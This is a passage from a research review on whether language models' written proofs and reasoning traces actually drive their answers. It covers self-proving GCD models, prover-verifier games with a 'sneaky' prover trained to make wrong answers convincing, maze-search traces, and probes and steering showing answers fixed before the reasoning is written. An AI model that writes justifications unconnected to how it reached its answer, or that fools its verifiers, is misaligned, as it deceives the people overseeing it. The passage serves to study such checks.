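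One of Amit and colleagues' experiments suggests that models trained to prove their answers still use the sieve. They trained self-proving models in 68 different bases, 17 for each number of distinct prime factors from one to four. Models in bases with more prime factors proved a few percentage points more of their answers. Euclid's algorithm works in any base, so a model that had switched to it entirely should benefit less from the base's factors. But bases with four distinct prime factors are all at least 210, so numbers written in them have few digits, which may make every kind of arithmetic easier. A proof also counts only if the answer is right, so the share of proved answers would change even if the base affected only the answers.

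### How to test the self-proving models

No one appears to have published a study of these models' internal computations, although their code and weights are public. Paradise, one of their creators, ended his lecture by listing further research, including provers for Lean-based languages and a single model that can satisfy many verifiers. The list did not include a study of how the existing models find their answers.

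The easiest test would be to repeat Charton's experiment on a self-proving model, measuring accuracy separately for each divisor. If the model still uses a sieve, its errors should follow his rule. For example, a model without 37 on its list would answer 2 whenever the right answer is 74. If the self-proving model uses Euclid's algorithm instead, its errors should depend mainly on how many divisions the inputs need. Comparing it with the model trained on divisors alone, in the same base and on the same inputs, would show whether the proof requirement changed the pattern.

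To test whether the answer and the proof have a common source, researchers would need to intervene on the activations. The inputs (240, 46) and (450, 46) suit this because they have the same divisor and the same last digits but different proofs. Researchers could patch activations from one run into the other to find the components that change the proof. They could then disable those components, for example by replacing their activations with an average over many inputs, and measure how often the model still gets the divisor right. If accuracy stays near 99%, the divisor comes from somewhere else. If accuracy collapses, a common source becomes much more likely, unless the same procedure also ruins the model trained on divisors alone, in which case the components may just be needed to read the inputs.

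### Games between a prover and a verifier

A short program can check a divisor, but no such program can check a solution in English to a school maths problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used a second, smaller language model as the checker. This verifier can be wrong, so a solution that it accepts is not strictly a certificate. Kirchner and colleagues try to make the verifier hard to fool by also training a model to fool it. A round of training goes as follows:

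1. The verifier reads solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for right answers with convincing solutions. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong answers with convincing solutions. The verifier's score determines what counts as convincing.
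3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The verifier in the main experiments had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues removed the prover's assigned roles and rewarded it only for a high score. With enough training, it still found wrong solutions that scored well, and they ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

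The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues, who introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, analysed a version with yes-or-no questions. In Paradise's summary of their results, if the verifier must commit to its rule first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier can be convinced of every true claim and of no false one. If the prover commits first, an equilibrium does not guarantee this, because the verifier's rule only has to work against that prover and may fail against others.

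Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. A prover trained only to get right answers became very accurate, but its solutions became harder to judge. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as the original model's, but it got about 60% of answers right, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

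The tax could well reflect a change in how the model computes. Self-proving models give the proof after the answer, but here the solution comes first and is also the model's chain of thought, so a reward for clear text affects the only place where the model can write down intermediate results. For example, solving a problem several times may help a model catch its own mistakes, but a text that has to be easy to check leaves less room for this. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that using one text for both purposes may have limited accuracy. They suggest letting one model reason without having to be clear and training another to turn its reasoning into a clear solution.

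### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee (2026) tried this suggestion in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to answer school maths problems correctly, then froze its weights. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's final answer and for convincing the verifier. In its sneaky role, it tries to present a wrong answer convincingly, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

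The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, a difference of about one problem. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. A single model trained for both correctness and checkability, with a method close to that of Kirchner and colleagues, got 22.3% right. The Llama model got 9.6% right before any of this training.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealised version of their game, in which the verifier commits to its scoring rule first. The players are in equilibrium exactly when:

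- the translator, in its ordinary role, always keeps the solver's final answer;
- the verifier gives the top score to every right answer that this translator presents;
- the verifier gives a score of zero to any text with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

A verifier that had all the right answers would make no errors, so the verifier in an equilibrium makes none on the texts it receives. No other text with a wrong answer can score above zero, because if one could, the sneaky translator would do better by writing it. The ordinary translator never changes the solver's answer, because any output that keeps the answer gets a higher reward than any output that does not.

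The first condition, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness, requires only that the translator's answer match the solver's. The theorem does not mention the solver's reasoning. Suppose the solver arrives at 18 through two mistakes that cancel out. A translator that ignores everything but the 18 and writes a correct textbook solution would satisfy all three conditions. The verifier would then accept that solution, even though it played no part in how the solver reached 18.

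The gap between 22.3% and 57.0% is also hard to interpret because the single model had no chain of thought before its proof, so it had to solve the problem in the same text that the verifier would score. Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy, besides the conflict between the two aims, and leave a version with a chain of thought to future work. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

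The result for the translator is easier to interpret because the solver's weights were frozen, so requiring a checkable solution could not have changed how it found its answers. The combined system still produced solutions written for a verifier, with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers of Lean provers sometimes divide the work similarly, using one model to reason and another to write the formal proof.

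### Why accuracy does not identify the source

If a model often answers correctly but cannot prove its answer, it has some way of answering that doesn't depend on having a complete certificate. A small gap between correct answers and proven ones doesn't show that the model lacks such a way. The annotated model of Amit and colleagues proves about 97% of its correct answers, but it could be using either one calculation that produces both the divisor and the pair or two separate mechanisms that both work well.

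The checker discards some of the evidence by rejecting every pair that follows a wrong answer. A better score for this purpose would ignore the printed answer and test whether the pair combines to give the true greatest common divisor. For example, if the model printed 1 for 240 and 46 and then the pair (−9, 47), the answer would be wrong but the pair would be right, since 240 × (−9) + 46 × 47 = 2. That would be surprising if both came from the same calculation.

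In 10,000 trials, the annotated model would give about 140 wrong answers. Its pairs fail about 2.6% of the time when the answer is right. If they failed independently of the answer, only about 4 of the 140 wrong answers would come with a wrong pair. If the answer and the pair had a common source, most of the 140 would. But a high number would still have other possible explanations. Inputs that need many divisions may be difficult for two separate mechanisms, or a wrong answer could cause a wrong pair if the mechanism that writes the pair uses the printed answer.

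Kim and Lee's system has the same problem. Its accuracy would be 56.9% whether the translator rewrote the solver's reasoning or read only its last line. To find out which it did, researchers could give the translator only the final answer, or a different solution with the same answer, and see whether the translation changes.

Accuracy can even change drastically while the method stays nearly the same. In one of Charton's experiments, the training pairs had greatest common divisors spread evenly from 1 to 100. After 266 rounds of training, a base-10 model gave the right answer for 81% of random pairs, and two rounds later for 4%. It still sorted the pairs into much the same groups by divisibility, but its answer for every pair with a greatest common divisor of 1, 3, 7 or 9 had changed from 1 to 73. Since about 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, the new answer for this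 one group accounted for most of the fall.

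## Models trained on reasoning steps that a program can check

The self-proving models print the answer before the proof. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write their working first. The task was to find a path through a maze, and a program can check every step of the search as well as the final path.

### Searching a maze with A*

The mazes are grids of 30 by 30 cells, each free or a wall. Given the walls, the start and the goal, the model has to print a path. A*, a search algorithm from 1968, finds one by keeping two lists. The open list holds cells the search has reached but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells it has finished with. For each open cell, A* adds g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps left to the goal. Here h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.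 A* moves the open cell with the lowest total to the closed list, puts that cell's free neighbours on the open list, and repeats this until the goal is on the closed list.

On a 3 by 3 grid with the start at (0, 0), the goal at (2, 0) and a wall at (1, 0) between them, A* does the following:

- close (0, 0); open (0, 1) with g = 1, h = 3
- close (0, 1); open (0, 2) with g = 2, h = 4, and (1, 1) with g = 2, h = 2
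- close (1, 1); open (1, 2) with g = 3, h = 3, and (2, 1) with g = 3, h = 1
- close (2, 1); open (2, 2) with g = 4, h = 2, and (2, 0) with g = 4, h = 0
- close (2, 0), the goal

After the second line, A* selects (1, 1) over (0, 2) because 2 + 2 is less than 2 + 4. The path runs through the five closed cells. In larger mazes, A* also closes many cells that are not on the path, and the traces are thousands of tokens long.

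The path is a witness, since a program can follow it and confirm that it reaches the goal. The trace adds a record of a search, which Valmeekam and colleagues' checker replays on its own open and closed lists. The checker rejects the trace at the first line that it cannot parse or that enters a wall, opens a cell not next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that is already closed or was never open. It also rejects traces that never close the goal or whose search leads to a different path from the one the model prints. It does not test whether the search was optimal, so a "valid" trace is a legal search but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

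### Correct traces, swapped traces and no traces

The networks had about 380 million parameters and the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, but started from random weights. Valmeekam and colleagues trained them on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. One model learned from the paths alone. Another learned to write the A* trace and then the path. For a third, they shuffled the traces so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with another maze's trace. They tested every model on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds.

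| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

When the model trained on correct traces solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, because it had learned to describe a search through some other maze, but it solved slightly more mazes. The difference in mazes solved was much larger when the models were trained on random-wall mazes. The model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

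Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that when traces help, their meaning isn't the reason. In a later paper, *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) suggest thinking of traces as additions to the prompt that the model learns to write. On this view, some extra text may raise the chance that the model solves a given problem, and training teaches the model to write such text, which doesn't have to make sense to a person. They recommend that users who need to trust a solution check the solution itself and ignore the trace.

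There are plausible reasons why an irrelevant trace can help. A swapped trace gives the model thousands of extra positions at which it can process the actual maze without printing the steps. Since the printed tokens carry no results forward, these positions add parallel computation but no depth. Swapped traces also have the right format and teach the model something about coordinates and neighbouring cells.

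### Whether the other model used its traces

The model trained on swapped traces can find paths without a relevant trace. A network trained on correct traces solves a similar number of Wilson mazes, but it may still find its paths by reading them off the trace.

One experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues suggests that correct traces do matter to the models trained on them. Using 50,000 Wilson mazes, they swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, and it was higher when all the traces were correct or all were swapped. They take this to mean that traces need to be consistent, not correct. But if the trace's content never affected the path, it is hard to see why mixing correct and swapped traces should lower accuracy. A model that sees only correct traces can learn to rely on them, and one that sees only swapped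 traces can learn to ignore them, but a model that sees both has to learn when to do each. The mixture may also be harder to learn to write, so the lower accuracy doesn't establish that the models use the traces' content.

The validity figures also understate how accurate the traces are. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on harder mazes.

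| Length of the A* trace, in tokens | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A single error makes a trace invalid, and the longest traces have around 850 lines, at about five tokens per line. If errors were independent, a model that got 99.92% of its lines right would write a valid trace of that length only about half the time. By the same estimate, the error rate per line nearly triples, from about 0.03% within the training range to about 0.08% on the hardest mazes outside it. But a trace with one bad line in 850 could still be the search that produced the path.

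The checker also found cases in which the path can't simply be the result of the trace. Across the five kinds of maze, 42.6% of outputs from the model trained on correct Wilson traces had no error, and another 8.2% contained a legal search but then gave a different path from the one the search had found. These may be mistakes in reading the trace rather than signs of a second method. The trace doesn't record which cell the search came from when it reached each new one, so the model has to work this out when it writes the path.

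The advantage of swapped traces mostly disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written in English. The model solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes when trained on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On the harder depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2% with paths alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped traces. The model trained on correct traces wrote a valid trace for every depth-first maze it solved. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with those for the small networks. On the depth-first mazes, though, only correct traces improved on paths alone, by 21 points, which is what we would expect if the model used the search it had written. On caves, the paths-only model did best.

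None of these experiments examined activations or edited a trained model's trace. A simple first test would be to give a swapped trace to the model trained on correct ones. If it still produced the right path, the path probably didn't come from the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues say they object to people treating such text as an explanation, but not to research on how the text helps the model.

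### Rewarding only the path

A model can learn from correct traces without being required to write them. In the next stage of the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with sixteen attempts at each maze and a reward that depended only on the path. A model could write a completely invalid search and still receive full reward for a path that worked.

The model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The gain came entirely from mazes solved with an invalid trace, which rose from about 11% to 50% of all mazes, while those solved with a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%.

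| Stage of reinforcement | Solved, valid trace | Solved, invalid trace | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45.6% | 10.6% | 43.8% |
| Middle | 53.8% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| End | 38.7% | 50.4% | 10.9% |

In the first half, the model solved more mazes with valid traces than before, and many more with invalid ones. Valid traces became rarer overall only in the second half. By the end, the most common fault was closing a cell that was not on the open list. This was the first error in 40% of traces, counting valid traces in the total, up from 18%. Some of these errors could be searches that skip a line, and others could be jumps to an unrelated part of the maze. The jumps would be much stronger evidence that the path comes from something other than the trace.

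The same reward had a different effect on the model trained on Wilson mazes, whose accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% while trace validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The models trained on partly swapped traces fit a pattern in which the reward strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. With a quarter of the traces swapped, validity among solved Wilson mazes rose from 84.9% to 91.9%, and with three quarters swapped it fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. Some of the variation may be chance. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the first stage for random-wall mazes from other starting weights, they reported a trace validity of 58.9% before any reinforcement, compared with 81.1% in the original run. (The new figure may be a share of all mazes, in which case it corresponds to about 91% of the solved ones.)

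Rewarding answers alone also has mixed effects on ordinary language models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's chain of thought after k tokens and forced it to answer. They compared pₖ, the probability of its eventual answer at that point, with p_T, the probability after the full text of T tokens, and averaged the difference over all cut-off points:

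score = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score of 0 means that the answer was equally likely no matter how much of the chain of thought the model had written. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only right answers. The score fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 points. On puzzles where the chain of thought ended up having little effect on the answer, the model learned about as well without writing one. This agrees with the theory of limited depth if those puzzles were short enough to solve without written steps.

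### School maths with a step checker

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swapped-trace experiment with problems that need longer chains of dependent steps. (The two research groups overlap, so this is a follow-up and not an independent reply.) Their problems are artificial exercises in school arithmetic. In one, each manatee has 18 ilea, which are parts of the gut; each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that; and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts:

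- manatees: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands: 21
- organs in each manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

A program checks whether each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. Puduppully and colleagues trained networks of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
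|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct, with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the last two models showed almost no ability to solve the longest problems. Swapped traces were no better than no trace, and they were worse on problems of moderate length. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, while their harder problems need more steps in sequence. Extra positions can't supply those steps unless the text there contains intermediate results. For long calculations, the correct model's advantage therefore seems to come from what its trace contains.

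A model can benefit from working that no checker would accept. With scrambled traces, the opening sentences are a jumble of names and numbers and every trace fails the check, but the model still solves three times as many 15-operation problems as a model with no trace. Scrambling only the first tenth makes no clear difference to accuracy at any length.

Even the model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones for long problems. Among its right answers to 23-operation problems, 31.6% had an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations. Of the 750 invalid traces, 352 could not be parsed and 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of those 377, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, as when a step uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and both are 21. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.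 The model could have obtained these 353 answers by carrying out the steps it wrote, so the 31.6% is not the share of answers that came from somewhere other than the trace. At 23 operations, the answer was right for 94% of problems with a valid trace and 32% of those with an invalid one. We would expect such a gap if the answer came from the trace, although harder problems could also cause errors in the trace and the answer separately.

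A model's traces can also show habits learned from the training data that look like planning. In training, questions were always about the last quantity in the chain, and the model's solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, the model sometimes continued towards the last one. For example, when asked for the salivary glands, it tended to work out the organs in the marsh as well. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share with such extra steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts.

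### Rewarding valid steps

Rewarding a model for valid proofs tests the requirement more directly. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train two small language models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*. The model receives facts and rules in English and a statement to prove. For example, given that Gary is nice, nice things are furry, things that are nice and furry are cold, and cold things are quiet, it can prove in three steps that Gary is quiet. The rules may also permit steps that the proof doesn't need, such as concluding that Gary is smart.

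Opedal and colleagues extended A* to this kind of search, in which one step can combine several earlier conclusions. The models first imitated its traces and then went through reinforcement learning. Every version of the reward was 0 unless the proof was valid. The simplest gave 1 for any valid proof, and others favoured efficient ones. If s is the total of the g + h values for the conclusions that the model's search used, and s* is the total for A* itself, a valid proof earned

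reward = 2^((s* − s) / s*)

so that a proof with the same total as A* earned 1 and one with twice the total earned ½.

Before training, the models proved almost nothing. After training, the larger one scored up to 93.5% on problems from ProofWriter, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given examples in its prompt, scored 79.6%. The plain reward for validity generally produced the most accurate models, while the other rewards produced more efficient ones.

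Requiring valid steps therefore taught the models to write valid proofs. But every statement in the data was provable and the output was judged only as a proof, so the models had no other answer to give. The experiment cannot show whether a model that already had another way of reaching an answer would stop using it.

Opedal and colleagues show that the kind of trace a model imitates can affect how much it must work out without writing it down. They compared A* with a perfect estimate of the remaining distance, which leads almost straight to the goal, and a search with no estimate, which explores more widely. The models never wrote out these estimates, so a model imitating the direct search must recognise a useful step before it has written the steps that follow, whereas a model imitating the wider search can write out its exploration. On a second set of problems with much longer searches,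 imitating the direct search gave efficient proofs but poor accuracy, and imitating the wider search gave the best accuracy of the three kinds of search they tried. Requiring short certificates may therefore move work from the text into the activations.

*VeriLogic* (2026) describes a reward for a model that reasons separately towards the possible verdicts on a statement, including "unknown". The model earns reward for the right final answer, the right verdict on each line of reasoning, a proof that passes the checker, and agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the final answer. There is no proof reward for the "unknown" line, because failing to prove a statement or its negation does not show that neither has a proof. The checks cover the verdicts and proofs but not every sentence of the reasoning, so a model could pass them even if some of those sentences had no effect on its answer.

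Yu and colleagues instead directly rewarded a model for making its answer depend on the text before it. They added their truncation score to the reward, along with a test of whether a second language model could find the answer from the chain of thought alone. Both measures rose, and accuracy was no lower than with a reward for answers only. Training can evidently change this dependence when the reward includes it. However, a model could raise the truncation score without using the intermediate steps, by keeping its answer improbable until the last few tokens, and the second language model is not a sound checker.

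There is still no version of the maze experiment that rewards one model for a correct path and an otherwise identical model for a correct path with a valid trace. Comparing how the two models respond to an edited trace would show whether requiring a valid trace changes how a model finds the path.

### Supervising the activations

A written trace constrains a model's text, and researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning apply a similar constraint to a model's activations. Valmeekam and colleagues note that this field has mostly used graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph, rather than the transformers behind language models. After each round of computation, the network has to use its activations to predict the state that a textbook algorithm would have reached, such as the shortest distances found so far. These intermediate targets are called hints.

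Early work found that training networks on an algorithm's intermediate steps, called hints, helps them apply the algorithm to larger inputs than those in training. But *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) changed the architecture and added a training objective that did not use these steps. Its networks, trained without hints, were competitive with hint-trained ones on a standard benchmark and better on several problems, including sorting. A year later, the same researchers' *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* combined hints with an architecture that restricts the network to a finite set of predefined states. These networks scored perfectly, and the researchers could prove that the learned algorithms were correct on any input. In this case, supervising the steps did determine which method the network learned, but only because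 the architecture allowed few others.

In *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2023) trained neural networks on an answer and its certificate together. The task was to find the maximum flow through a network of pipes. Suppose pipes run from a source to points A and B with capacities 3 and 2, and from A and B to a sink with capacities 2 and 3. The maximum flow is 4, with 2 through each point. Cutting the pipe from the source to B and the pipe from A to the sink would stop all flow to the sink. These two pipes have a total capacity of 4, so no flow can be larger. A minimum cut like this one always has the same capacity as the maximum flow, so it can serve as the certificate.

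Networks that learned flows and cuts together learned better and found better solutions, but in the greatest-common-divisor experiments, learning to write proofs did not improve the answers. One likely reason for the gain with flows and cuts is that the standard flow algorithm has almost found the cut by the time it stops. When no more flow can get through, the points that can still receive more from the source are on one side of the cut (here, only A), and the rest are on the other. A network that learned this algorithm would get both the answer and the certificate from the same calculation. The gain could also occur if the two calculations were separate but shared some activations, which the extra training signal improved.

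## Finding and changing the answer before the justification is written

Networks that learn flows and cuts together produce certificates because researchers supply certificates in training. A network can also learn to compute certificates that its training doesn't require. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) found this in NeuroSAT, a graph neural network trained only to answer yes or no.

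### The assignments inside NeuroSAT

NeuroSAT's task is to say whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, such as:

- A or B
- (not A) or B
- (not A) or (not B)
- A or (not B)

Each of the four ways to set A and B breaks one clause, so the answer is no. If the last clause were "A or B", the answer would be yes, because A = false and B = true would satisfy every clause. This assignment is a witness because a program can check it by substituting the values into each clause. The training formulas came in pairs like this, one satisfiable and one not, that differed by a single "not", so they can't be told apart by crude statistics such as the number of clauses. For each formula, the network received only the correct answer, yes or no.

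NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers for each clause and for each literal, which is a variable or its negation. In each round, it updates these numbers by passing information between connected clauses and literals. After 26 rounds, it computes a score for every literal, and the average score is its answer. On new formulas with 40 variables, it was right 85% of the time, with 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones.

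On a satisfiable formula that the network gets right, the scores stay low for several rounds and then nearly all jump to a confident yes. At about the same time, the literals' activations separate into two clusters, one for literals that are true in a satisfying assignment and one for those that are false. Selsam and colleagues sorted the literals by cluster, tried both ways of labelling the clusters true and false, and found a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, almost as many as the 73% the network had classified correctly. Forty variables have about a trillion possible assignments, so two guesses would hardly ever succeed by luck. The clustering method also used no training labels, so it could not have learned to solve formulas itself.

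NeuroSAT therefore seems to discover that a formula is satisfiable by finding an assignment. Selsam and colleagues did not alter the activations to confirm this, but other results also suggest that the network learned to search. When run for four times as many rounds, it solved 25% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, up from under 10% in the original 26 rounds. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable graph problems, such as colouring, translated into formulas. Requiring a network like this to print the assignment would add little to its computation except a step that prints it.

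The same architecture learned something quite different when Selsam and colleagues trained it on formulas in which every unsatisfiable case contained one of three small contradictions. This second network, NeuroUNSAT, classified all the test formulas correctly, apparently by recognising the contradictions, which the researchers think it had memorised. This was easier than searching for a satisfying assignment, and the network learned to do it instead. The models that learn to find greatest common divisors from the numbers' last digits are a similar case.

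*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) tracks NeuroSAT's activations from round to round and finds that they increasingly solve a relaxed version of the problem, in which each variable is a vector instead of true or false. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) also recovered assignments from networks trained only to predict whether a formula is satisfiable, and trained other networks to output assignments directly. One of the latter solved 68.8% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, close to NeuroSAT's 70%. It was trained on tens of thousands of formulas and NeuroSAT on millions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a network to output assignments.

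*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) uses a version of the architecture to guide which variables a conventional solver tries first. With this guidance, the solver solves 10% more competition problems in the standard time.

### Reading a language model's answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether language models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. They used five small models trained to follow instructions: two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

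- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether a statement follows from premises, for example about the order of three books on a shelf
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer yes and questions it went on to answer no. They used the difference between the two averages, which is a direction in activation space, as the probe. A new question scores highly if its activations point in that direction.

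The probe predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Its performance is measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" question a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Logic: accuracy without a chain of thought | Logic: accuracy with one | Logic: AUC | Anachronisms: AUC |
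|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 | 0.997 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 0.999 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 | 1.000 |

The AUC was also at least 0.99 for social questions and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. A chain of thought raised accuracy, averaged over the five models, by about 10 points on logic and 1 point on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers to the logic questions while writing the chain of thought, and usually compute their answers to the others beforehand.

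The pattern holds less clearly within the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing, but its answers were also the easiest to predict in advance. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. Perhaps the weaker model was often guessing and had no settled answer to find. Sport also fits the pattern poorly, because writing helped there almost as much as on logic (9 points) and the probes still did well.

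A model can also have an answer early and still be influenced by what it writes. Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots on questions the models had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead inserted a chain of thought containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed on questions about anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect.

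### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. They pushed towards "no" on questions that the model had correctly answered yes, and towards "yes" on the others. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. They needed this control because a strong enough push in any direction damages a model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing changes half of its yes-or-no answers. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models, which random pushes disturbed less.

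The models often invented facts to support the answer the researchers had steered them towards. One model normally answered no when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. In other cases, the facts were true but the answer did not follow from them. For example, one model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

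In a sample of 200 steered responses, another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled 47 as having false premises from which the answer followed, 40 as having true premises from which it did not follow, and 108 as having both false premises and an answer that did not follow. Incoherent reasoning was therefore more common than false premises that supported the answer. When GPT-5-mini labelled the same responses again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

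These examples don't settle whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. In the Messi example, steering changed the text, and the answer may have followed from the text. The limes example looks like stronger evidence that the answer didn't come from the text, but the steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer and may have pushed it directly towards "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the model answers.

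Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9, and steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push. They suggest that such models rely more on what they write. The method may also be unsuited to this model, which sends each token through only some of its components.

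### Decisions to use a tool

Two other reasoning models gave stronger results. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. They trained a probe to predict the decision from activations just before the first token of reasoning. Across the two models and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.90 in the other. The AUC fell early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The decision predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

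Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered along the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool". They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the results at the strongest setting, with 100 test examples in each cell:

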